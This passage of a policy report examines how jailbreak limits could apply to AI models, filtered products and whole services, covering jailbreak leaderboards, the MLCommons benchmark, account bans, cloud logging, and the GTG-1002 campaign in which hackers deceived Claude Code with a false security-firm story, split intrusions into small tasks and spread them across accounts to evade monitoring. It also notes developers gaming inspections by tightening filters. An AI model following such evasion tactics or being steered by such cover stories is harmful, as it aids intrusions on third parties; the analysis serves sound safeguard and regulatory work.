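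Running every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 more. Attacks that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72, where the 75% cut-off for a universal jailbreak applied. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were half as many hand-built attacks, but they produced 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

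The researchers ran all of these tests through the companies' own APIs, so the models' refusal training was in place, along with whatever filters each company applies to API traffic. The leaderboard therefore measures products with filters, even though it lists them by model name. The researchers also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the API blocked them before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's API blocked every request. The other products' block rates varied greatly by field. The table shows the block rates for the more technical half of the requests and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

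| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked before the model answered | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of a universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5: blocked before the model answered | Grok 4.5: cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 2.8% | $307 | 38.9% | $102 |
| Biological | 97.2% | none found | 80.6% | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 2.8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
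| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology is the only field in which both APIs blocked most of the plain requests, and the only one in which the random search found no universal jailbreak. But blocking requests doesn't explain all the results. Grok's API blocked more than a third of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was its easiest field to break. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked just 2.8% of the same requests, but it yielded no universal jailbreak. Either the model's own training or a filter on its answers stopped the attacks on Sol, and an outsider can't easily tell which. The leaderboard therefore can't show who complies with a limit on the model, though this hardly matters for a limit on the deployed system.

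The leaderboard doesn't measure the whole service either. Its cost formula includes the price of the queries but not the cost of banned accounts or false documents. The first stage alone required 60,000 requests per product, nearly all of them for help with weapons or hacking. A real attacker who sent that many might lose several accounts.

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard. It requires that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help from a model in the five fields. The text refers to "models", but the accompanying advice mostly covers filters on questions and answers, and monitors for the model's reasoning and internal signals. A developer could meet the standard without retraining its model.

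The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts a prompt based on the target's responses, because running them at this scale would be too expensive. The technique that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 is an adaptive attack. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol therefore mean that many fixed, mostly public techniques failed, and more patient attackers might do better.

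A legal minimum based on the cost figures would be hard to apply when a search finds no successful attack, because the formula then gives only a lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed. The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and Sol comes from similar reasoning. The lower bound on cost rises as the tester tries more attacks without success. If the law required a cost of at least $20,000, neither product could pass on this test, however strong it was, until someone paid for a longer search.

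The estimates also depend on the attacker's assumed strategy. FAR.AI assumes an attacker who tries each jailbreak on a few requests and drops the weak ones early. The median cost to this attacker across the five fields is $393 for Gemini and $164 for Grok. An attacker who tests every jailbreak in full would pay about $3,300 for Gemini and $925 for Grok. Under a $1,000 minimum, Grok fails against both attackers, while Gemini passes only against the second. The products ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the method is more reliable for ranking products than for deciding whether one meets a fixed minimum.

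### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, designed its jailbreak test to work on either a bare model or a product with several models and filters inside. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) require only that the "system under test" accept a prompt and return an answer. They expect products with filters to do better, especially when the model inside is strong. But the first release tests only bare models, eight open-weight ones that the researchers ran through the hosting company Together AI.

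Each model first answered 264 harmful requests in plain form, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. It then answered the same requests rewritten with jailbreaks. The researchers used twelve attacks but left one out of the results because their AI judge couldn't score it properly. Across the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap:

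resilience gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

The comparison separates two problems that an attack success rate combines. Some models answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, while others refuse the plain request but answer a disguised version. On violent crime, the models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of the plain requests and 16.67% of the disguised ones. On hate, they gave unsafe answers to 17.71% of the plain requests, and disguising the requests raised that rate by only about four percentage points.

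But limiting only the gap would be a mistake. On sexual content, the unsafe share of answers fell under attack, from 20.31% to 17.67%. That negative gap would satisfy any cap, even though more than one answer in six was still unsafe. Three of the five larger models also had negative gaps overall. Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether those models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave answers that the judge couldn't decode. A model too weak to follow a coded instruction would look robust on this measure.

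The group would fail a 5% cap on the share of unsafe answers even without an attack, but this is due as much to the choice of requests as to the models. The researchers kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had already answered unsafely, so the rates don't estimate how often a model would answer harmful requests unsafely in general.

The judge also made many errors when the researchers checked it against human ratings, passing 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagging 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. If it had flagged safe answers that often throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe model would have scored about 38% unsafe. The models averaged 18.65% under attack, so the judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark than in the check. Nobody can therefore correct the results by subtracting a known error. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates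 as precise and rely on grades relative to a reference model. In its own check, FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. Either error could decide whether a product meets a 5% limit.

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts, the code behind them and the details of the judge secret. It publishes the method, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, and lets authorised auditors see the rest. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, and avoids giving out working jailbreaks. But it would cause a problem under a legal limit, because a company facing a fine would want to see the prompts its model had failed on, and the regulator would then need new ones. Controlled access for the company's lawyers and outside experts might solve part of this, but it would slow the procedure.

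### What an outsider can test

Anyone with an API account and enough money can technically test a product with its filters, but whether they can do so legally is less certain. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly because the companies' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing, and a company may ban a tester's account just as it would an attacker's. They also worried about secrecy, because every prompt sent to a hosted product reaches the company's servers, and the company might keep it.

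A test result for a hosted product can also go out of date within days, because the company can change a classifier or its threshold without telling anyone. Even the MLCommons panel of downloadable models shrank from ten to eight because Together AI changed its catalogue shortly after the selection. A regulator would need either to repeat the tests or to require the company to report changes.

A threshold also gives developers an incentive to game the test. Anthropic's 2025 prototype shows that a developer can achieve robustness by refusing almost half of all traffic. A developer that knew the inspection date could tighten its filters for the test and loosen them afterwards. The inspector could make this harder by testing without warning through ordinary accounts, and by sending harmless requests in the same session to see how many the product refuses.

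The model alone doesn't change until the developer retrains it, so anyone with a copy can repeat a test. To test a closed model, however, a laboratory needs a copy, or at least a version of the API with the filters off. FAR.AI could not have measured Fable 5's own refusals with its plain requests, because none of them reached the model. The UK AI Security Institute needed OpenAI's cooperation when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a test The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

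Outsiders also lack an unprotected version of the model to compare answers with, so FAR.AI built its scoring lists from the answers of a jailbroken Chinese open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is a sensible substitute, but if the tested model can give dangerous details that DeepSeek can't, an answer could match the list and still omit the most dangerous ones, or include some that aren't on the list.

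Developers sometimes give outside testers access. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their system. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can choose the tester, the version and the date. To enforce a limit on the model alone, a regulator would need a legal right of access, at least for closed models. Under a limit on the product, the regulator could start testing with an ordinary account, although it would still need the company's records to find out which version it had tested.

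## Account monitoring and bans: the 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group of hackers had been using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The company labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers attacked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, a defence that tests of a model and its filters don't cover.

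### What the hackers asked Claude to do

The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs on its own. They built software around it that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned these to separate copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for instance to approve the move from scouting to attack.

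Anthropic calls this jailbreaking because it trains Claude not to take part in attacks. But many of the jobs would have been acceptable if the hackers' story had been true. Security firms scan their clients' networks all the time, often with the same open-source tools that this group connected to Claude. The jobs were harmful because the networks' owners had not agreed to them, and nothing in the requests revealed this lack of consent.

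Such a campaign would be hard to count in a jailbreak test. If the test's forbidden requests include scanning a network for weaknesses, a model can pass only by refusing defenders who ask for the same help. If scanning is left out, the hackers could get thousands of useful answers without raising the attack success rate. The same dilemma applies to a classifier that judges one exchange at a time.

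### Two weeks to detection, ten days of bans

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress more details in December 2025. According to his prepared statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of several automated systems raised an alarm, and staff began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days they traced the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Some accounts may therefore have kept working for more than three weeks after the first attack.

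The volume of their activity apparently gave the hackers away, and nobody could have seen it by looking at a single request. Anthropic writes that Claude handled thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, which no human team could match. The company first reported thousands per second and corrected this a day later.

Looking at one account would also not have been enough, because the group spread the work over many accounts, which handled different parts of the attacks on different targets. The group also hid where its traffic came from. LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that Graham told the hearing Anthropic would have flagged the activity earlier if it had known the users were in China. A limit on the whole service would therefore have to cover how well a company links accounts that belong to the same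 people.

Before Anthropic banned all the accounts, the hackers had taken passwords and private data and created hidden ways back into some victims' systems. Anthropic saw signs that the hackers had passed this access to other teams. The bans stopped the hackers from using Claude but could not remove them from networks they had already entered. Anthropic's warning probably helped those victims more than the bans did.

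At the hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. He suggested that any request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Flagging these requests might have caught the group sooner, but it would also flag every company that uses Claude to check its security.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

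Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. He added that existing tools could do what Anthropic's report described. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, answered that the company had shared the indicators privately. He also said that building the software around Claude had taken a lot of human work.

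Most of this criticism is about how new and autonomous the attack was. That matters little here, because a service would need to catch human hackers too. But the lack of detail also makes the monitoring hard to judge. The two-week figure comes from Anthropic, and its report doesn't say how many accounts it banned.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American service over a private model. She told CyberScoop that the hackers may have wanted people to notice them. If so, a group that wanted to stay hidden might have lasted much longer than two weeks. But this is speculation, and the hackers' efforts to disguise their traffic suggest that they wanted to avoid detection, at least for a while.

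A company can also report only the campaigns it notices, so its reports don't show what share of misusers its account monitoring catches. Monitoring does catch far more than one unusual case. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with more than 30 groups.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had described the underlying problem in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, a post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a model usually lacks the context that determines whether a request is harmful. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tries to get someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The malicious content is in the document, which the model never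 receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, such as in the scanners that check incoming email. Engineers have long judged other machines in a similar way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which safety engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather.

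The argument challenges any jailbreak limit, whether it applies to the model or the deployed system. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable and are more worried about misuse that needs no jailbreak, like the phishing email. A product could meet the strictest limit and still write that email. GTG-1002 falls between a jailbreak and this kind of misuse, because the hackers had to deceive Claude, but did so with a story that many honest customers could tell truthfully.

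They also explain why it is easier to judge an account than a request. An investigator can take time to read what may be hundreds of queries, and may be able to use an attack that has already happened as evidence of the user's intent. The risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter some people. But in 2024 they found little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

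One reply is that some requests are dangerous whoever makes them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for sexual images of children, which they say a model should always refuse to make. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, but that refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

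Given that concession, the question is largely how much honest users lose when the model refuses. Refusal makes sense when few of them would miss the answer, which seems clearly true of complete instructions for a nerve agent. Narayanan and Kapoor were less worried about weapons information, at least for pathogens. They argued that it was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work, where most questions would be about ordinary biology. Their claim that the information was already online has become a weaker argument as models have improved. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to its own high-risk threshold, and Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards.

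*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful. This seems right for jailbreak limits too. A ban comes only after the service has noticed suspicious activity, so it is much more useful against a hacking campaign that needs thousands of answers than against an attacker who needs only one.

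### What bans do to the numbers

An invented example shows why the form of the limit matters. Suppose an attacker keeps asking a service for forbidden help. With probability q, the service flags an attempt, blocks it and immediately bans the account. An attempt that it doesn't flag succeeds with probability p. An account then lasts 1/q attempts on average. The last of these is the one that gets flagged, which leaves (1 − q)/q unflagged attempts, so

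expected successes per account = p(1 − q)/q

If p is 0.02 and q is 0.10, each account yields 0.18 successes on average. To get 18 successes, the attacker needs about 100 accounts and 1,000 attempts. If the service blocked flagged attempts but never banned accounts, the attacker would get the same 18 successes from 1,000 attempts on one account. The table adds two invented prices for opening an account.

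| | No bans | Bans, $5 per account | Bans, $200 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Accounts needed | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total cost of accounts | $5 or $200 | $500 | $20,000 |

The service meets a 5% cap on the success rate per attempt in all three columns, so a developer gets no credit under that cap for banning anyone. A limit stated as a cost per success would reflect both the bans and the price of a new account. Each success costs about $28 when accounts are cheap and about $1,100 when they are expensive. A limit stated in hours would work the same way if opening an account took time.

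The law could take bans into account by capping the chance that an account gets at least one success before the service bans it, which is about 15% in this example. This cap would reward services for banning accounts, but it would not reflect how easily an attacker can open another account.

The example also assumes that the ban is immediate. If a flagged account instead stays open during review and the attacker makes another 500 attempts, he can expect nine more successes, 50 times what the account would otherwise have yielded. So the ten days that Anthropic spent finding and banning accounts could matter more to a limit than the accuracy of its alarms. The attacker can also make his requests look more innocent. If that lowers q from 0.10 to 0.01, he needs about nine accounts for his 18 successes instead of 100.

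A service could act faster by banning users at the first alarm, but it would also ban many honest ones. Anthropic's newest weapons filters would block about 0.05% of real traffic. If those blocks were random, someone who sent 2,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, a virologist would probably lose her account much sooner than most people. A law that rewarded bans would therefore need a limit on mistaken bans.

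### Testing a service that bans the tester

An ordinary jailbreak test is hard to run on the whole service. If the company treats testers like any other users, it bans them, and they spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. If the company exempts their accounts, the test no longer includes the bans.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer that checks users' identities when they sign up. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a set level. The developer suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, warns the users, and bans them if they continue. Staff report the worst cases to the authorities.

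The developer splits the test into two parts. In the main part, hired attackers look for jailbreaks. The service tells them each time it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. A separate team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Testers can't legally use some methods, presumably including stolen documents, so experts adjust the result to account for them.

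In the invented example above, if the second team needed three hours to open each account, 100 accounts would add 300 hours, or about 17 hours per success. Clymer and colleagues then use the extra time to estimate risk:

chance of success after (r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q without them

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time he loses to jailbreaking and replacing accounts. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and he can use two a day. Without safeguards, he gets them in 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes him another 40 days, he needs 70 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer combines this with expert estimates of how long attackers are willing to keep trying, since some will give up before then.

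This method lets a limit on hours or cost account for bans, but the result depends heavily on expert judgement. If one expert thinks a stolen identity costs $20 and another thinks it costs $200, their estimates of the cost of defeating the service could differ by a factor of ten. Clymer and colleagues call their risk estimate a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is reasonable when a developer uses the model to decide what to fix, but less so when a regulator uses it to impose fines.

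The safety case also covers only novices with less than $30,000. In the table, $20,000 worth of accounts would use up most of a novice's money but would be a small expense for a state. The developer also gives itself a month to repair its safeguards after a new jailbreak appears. In one simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak came out. A month for repairs works if attackers need several months, but GTG-1002 did its damage in less than one. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when an attacker can cause serious harm quickly or with only a few requests.

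A regulator could also test the bans directly by opening 20 ordinary accounts without telling the company and counting the attempts before each ban. This would give a rough estimate of q, and would take about 200 attempts if q were 0.10. The company might connect the accounts and ban them all at once, which would also be a useful result. But the regulator would need 20 identities that passed the company's checks, and probably legal permission to use them.

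### Identity checks and privacy

Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive, and they can also give a service some of the context that its model lacks. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for security firms, and Claude had no way to verify this. An AI company could ask for the firm's registration and for proof that the network's owner had ordered a security test. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for university virologists, in which the developer would verify their identities, give them abilities that it withholds from the public, and ban them if they broke the terms.

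Such vetted access would reduce the harm that strict safeguards do to legitimate work, but a legal test would then need a separate list of forbidden requests for vetted users, as it would for Mythos 5. Vetted accounts are also more valuable to steal. A state group could take over a researcher's login or set up its own security firm, and then face weaker filters than the public does.

Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a service that looks for attackers has to watch all its users. Anthropic could tell that GTG-1002 worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks and stopped at weekends, which helped it identify the group. Similar logs would reveal any other customer's habits, medical questions or unpublished code. If bans counted towards compliance, companies could comply more easily by keeping more logs, linking more accounts and checking more passports. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest monitoring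 and reporting standards for anyone who hosts a model, which would extend this monitoring to much smaller companies.

A limit on the model or on the product with filters creates much less of this pressure, because the company can delete an exchange once a filter has checked it. This is probably the best argument against applying the limit to the whole service. A law could reduce the problem by restricting how long companies keep logs and what they use them for. But Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002, so if it had deleted its logs after a few days, investigators might have lost the records of the beginning of the campaign. Some business customers already have agreements that exempt them from logging, and a developer could hardly claim credit for monitoring their traffic.

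## API customers and cloud platforms

A developer can ban someone who misuses its model only if it can distinguish that person from its other users. In its own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, it usually can, because one company trains the model, runs the filters, keeps the logs and manages the accounts. But many people use the same models through another company's product, where two or three companies share these jobs. Lawmakers who set a limit on the deployed system would have to decide which company is responsible for each job.

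### Who controls each layer

A deployer that uses the developer's API sends its users' questions to the developer. OpenAI's automated safety systems check this traffic, and by default OpenAI keeps logs of it for up to 30 days to look for abuse. But OpenAI's customer is the deployer, so OpenAI can act against a single end user only if the deployer attaches an optional user identifier. Otherwise the deployer has to ban the user.

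Deployers can also rent models from a cloud company such as AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, and who runs the safeguards then depends on both the cloud and the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and says they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft's filters check the requests, and its employees may review samples that look abusive. OpenAI never sees the prompts, so its account monitoring and bans don't apply to anyone who uses the same model through Microsoft. Microsoft's monitoring may be just as good, but a regulator would have to examine it separately.

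By contrast, Anthropic operates the service that runs Claude on the same cloud, even on Microsoft's hardware, and reviews the content that its safety systems flag, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for models, lacks Anthropic's automatic fallback. If Fable 5 blocks a request there, the customer's own software has to pass it to another model of the customer's choice. Two deployers could therefore both offer Fable 5 with its filters on and still give different answers to the same blocked request.

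Google adds very little filtering of its own to Claude. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one extra classifier, which looks for child sexual abuse material in images. The other filters come with Anthropic's models.

On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, the company holding Fable 5 users' data changed within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that at the June launch customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people read them. By November, after Fable 5 had returned to cloud platforms, AWS kept the data itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS runs automated checks on all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic, stores it for up to 30 days, and may have its staff review whatever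 a classifier flags. It does not share the stored text with Anthropic. An inspector checking how well Fable 5's users on Bedrock were monitored would therefore have had to ask Anthropic in June and AWS in November.

This division also helps attackers who spread their work across platforms. If the GTG-1002 hackers had split their jobs among Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Foundry, nobody would have had all the logs.

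Some customers change the model itself through fine-tuning, in which they supply examples and the host trains a private copy on them. This can weaken the refusals that the developer trained in. Microsoft therefore tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses and records each as deployable or not deployable. This is already a pass-or-fail safety limit on one customer's model, although it is set by Microsoft and not by law. AWS reserves the right to run classifiers on fine-tuned models and to bill customers for training jobs that fail its tests, according to the June 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A developer's test of the original model is weak evidence of how a fine-tuned copy will behave, and European law has rules on when the customer becomes responsible for the copy.

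| Route | Who runs the filters | Who can loosen them | Who keeps logs to detect abuse | Who can ban an end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | developer | developer | developer | developer |
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless it exempts the deployer | deployer; OpenAI if it has an identifier |
| OpenAI model on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | deployer within limits, Microsoft beyond them | Microsoft, unless it exempts the deployer | deployer |
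| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for flagged content | deployer |
| Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic supplies them; AWS adds later checks | Anthropic | AWS, unless the deployer is exempt | deployer |
| Fine-tuned copy | whoever hosts it | as for the host's other models, but training can also weaken refusals | the host | deployer |

### Looser filters and missing logs

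Microsoft lets every customer change how strict its filters are. Microsoft says the default settings block hate and fairness, self-harm, sexual and violent content of medium severity or worse. Customers need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, and they can apply only if a Microsoft account team manages them or they belong to an eligible programme. The same restriction applies to changes in abuse monitoring.

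A test at the default setting would not cover a deployer that had raised the threshold, so the regulator could instead test the loosest setting that any customer can choose without approval. If the product passes at that setting, no ordinary customer's choice of filter setting should make it fail, and only the approved exceptions would need separate tests. But none of Microsoft's four filter categories is specifically about hacking or pathogens, so for a limit on weapons help, these thresholds may matter less than the safeguards that customers cannot adjust.

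Exemptions from logging matter more. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers judged each interaction separately, so they would probably have missed a campaign like GTG-1002's. Customers with the exemption are responsible for their users' compliance. Microsoft's version stops storage and human review, but automated checks may continue. If these detect serious or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow or suspend the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review again.

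Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest public model when it released Fable 5, because misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts. This was difficult for many customers in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise it reached with more than 100 of them. The logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns in them, and any alerts go to the customer's staff. Until this is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so a large bank's traffic may be monitored less than a hobbyist's. On Bedrock, the exemption runs to the end of 2026.

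OpenAI has a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI learns the type and severity of each alert, though not the content behind it, and can use that to restrict a customer. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, which works well when a thief has stolen an employee's login but badly when the customer is the attacker. This difference would matter under a limit on the whole service. Anthropic presumably relies on its choice of eligible customers to keep attackers out. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption for certain models while it investigates severe risks, but it promises advance written notice, which might warn the people it is investigating.

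### How much a deployer's instructions matter

Nearly every deployer also writes a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It might tell the model to act as a tutor or to keep its answers short. Two studies from 2026 found that such ordinary instructions had large effects on how easily jailbreaks worked in small models.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested three known jailbreak methods on seven open models. They used each method to write attacks for 50 harmful requests against a model with no system prompt. They then sent the same attacks to the same model with one of five personas, such as a conscientious or an agreeable one. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request, whatever the persona.

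Under one of the three jailbreaks, Llama 2 7B complied with 2% of requests when it had no persona and 58% when its system prompt gave it a conscientious one. The other four personas produced rates between 10% and 44%. The model would therefore meet a 5% cap if tested without a persona, but exceed it with any of the five. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and jailbreak, at least one persona made the jailbreak more successful. But no persona did so reliably. For Llama 2 7B, the conscientious persona added 56 percentage points under the first jailbreak, 4 under another and none under the third.

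Personas lowered another model's rate from 54% to as little as 2%. These drops are less convincing than the increases because the researchers had tuned the attacks to the model without a persona, whereas someone attacking a real chatbot would tune them to that chatbot.

Personality descriptions differ from the instructions companies usually write, so Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts that people had shared online. On a model with a 14% jailbreak success rate, a philosophy tutor's instructions raised the rate to 64%, while those of an engineer who speeds up code lowered it to 4%. Rewording a prompt also changed the rate. The agreeable persona gave 6% as first written, but ten rewordings of it averaged 18.4%. A chatbot's certificate might therefore stop being valid after someone rewords its instructions.

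*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar spread across many more system prompts. The researchers had an AI write 100 system prompts for Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model, and sent the model 2,622 test prompts under each one. The jailbreak success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. They apparently scored the answers by searching for refusal phrases, which can greatly overstate success, so the spread is more informative than the rates themselves.

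Neither experiment shows how much a system prompt affects the jailbreak resistance of a frontier model behind filters. The models were small, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and had no outside classifiers. The chatbot's personality might have little effect on a classifier that reads the question and answer. That would favour testing the product with its filters, since those results may carry over between deployers better than results for the model alone.

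### Can a few test prompts certify a chatbot?

Fully testing every deployer's configuration would take a huge number of queries. Helm and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer. They send a new configuration a small random sample of the test prompts and convert its answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They use these numbers to find fully tested configurations that answer in similar ways, then estimate the new configuration's success rate by combining its rate on the sample with the rates of those similar configurations.

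They used this to pick out the riskiest quarter of the Gemma configurations. The method scored 0.62 with five prompts, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.25 and perfect selection scores 1. If 50 fully tested configurations were enough for the map, a regulator could screen 1,000 with about 179,000 queries instead of 2.6 million.

But a ranking doesn't show whether a configuration meets a legal limit. All 100 Gemma configurations would fail a 5% cap, so knowing which ones were worst would not help a regulator. In a separate experiment on 79 models, the best method was still wrong by about 11 percentage points on average when it used five prompts, which is about twice the cap.

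For a strong product, plain sampling works better. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance that 59 randomly chosen attacks would all fail is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

so 59 failures in a row give about 95% confidence that the rate on the full set is below 5%. A product with a true rate of 1% would pass this check a little more than half the time. One with a rate of 4% might need more than a thousand attempts to show that it was under the limit. The best use for the prediction is probably to decide which configurations to test in full.

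Queries may not be the main expense. Helm and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 1.5 million queries elsewhere in their study, so at that price a full test would cost less than $2. Frontier models cost much more per query, but hiring a skilled person to spend a week adapting attacks to one chatbot costs even more. A set of fixed prompts is cheaper but doesn't replace that person's work.

### A support chatbot under three limits

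Suppose a company with 20 employees sells heat pumps online. It rents a frontier model through an API and puts a support chatbot on its website. It writes a system prompt telling the model to be warm and patient, and connects two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds of up to $100. Visitors don't need to log in. An attacker could use the chatbot to get free access to a frontier model and ask it for malware, or talk it into refunding an order he never made.

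If the limit applies to the model alone, the developer tests each new model, pays for the tests and is liable if it fails. The heat-pump company has no duties and at most pays a higher price for the model. But the developer's test doesn't include the company's instructions. If the instruction to be warm and patient raises the jailbreak success rate from 2% to 20%, nobody has broken the law. The developer also wouldn't test the refund trick, because no general list of forbidden requests would include issuing a refund.

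If the limit applies to the developer's product, the developer has to test its API with the filters on, at the loosest setting that ordinary customers can choose. The company building the chatbot still has no testing to do unless it gets permission to weaken a safeguard. If it rents an OpenAI model through Foundry, however, Microsoft's filters protect the chatbot, so Microsoft would have to run the test and bear the liability, and OpenAI's results from its own API would not be enough.

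If the limit applies to the chatbot, the company itself has to test it and is liable for the result. A test that took 40 hours at $150 an hour, which are invented but plausible figures, would cost $6,000. The company would need a new test whenever it rewrote the instructions, added a tool or moved to a newer model. Four tests a year would cost $24,000, which may be more than the chatbot saves. The company would also need its provider's permission to run the tests. If the chatbot failed, the company could change the instructions, remove a tool or buy another filter, but it could not retrain the model.

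Still, only the company can fix some of the problems. It alone knows what its refund tool is for and can require visitors to enter an order number or block someone who keeps probing. It seems reasonable to hold a deployer responsible for its tools and for any safeguards it has loosened, but much less reasonable to hold it responsible for a universal jailbreak of a model it rents unchanged.

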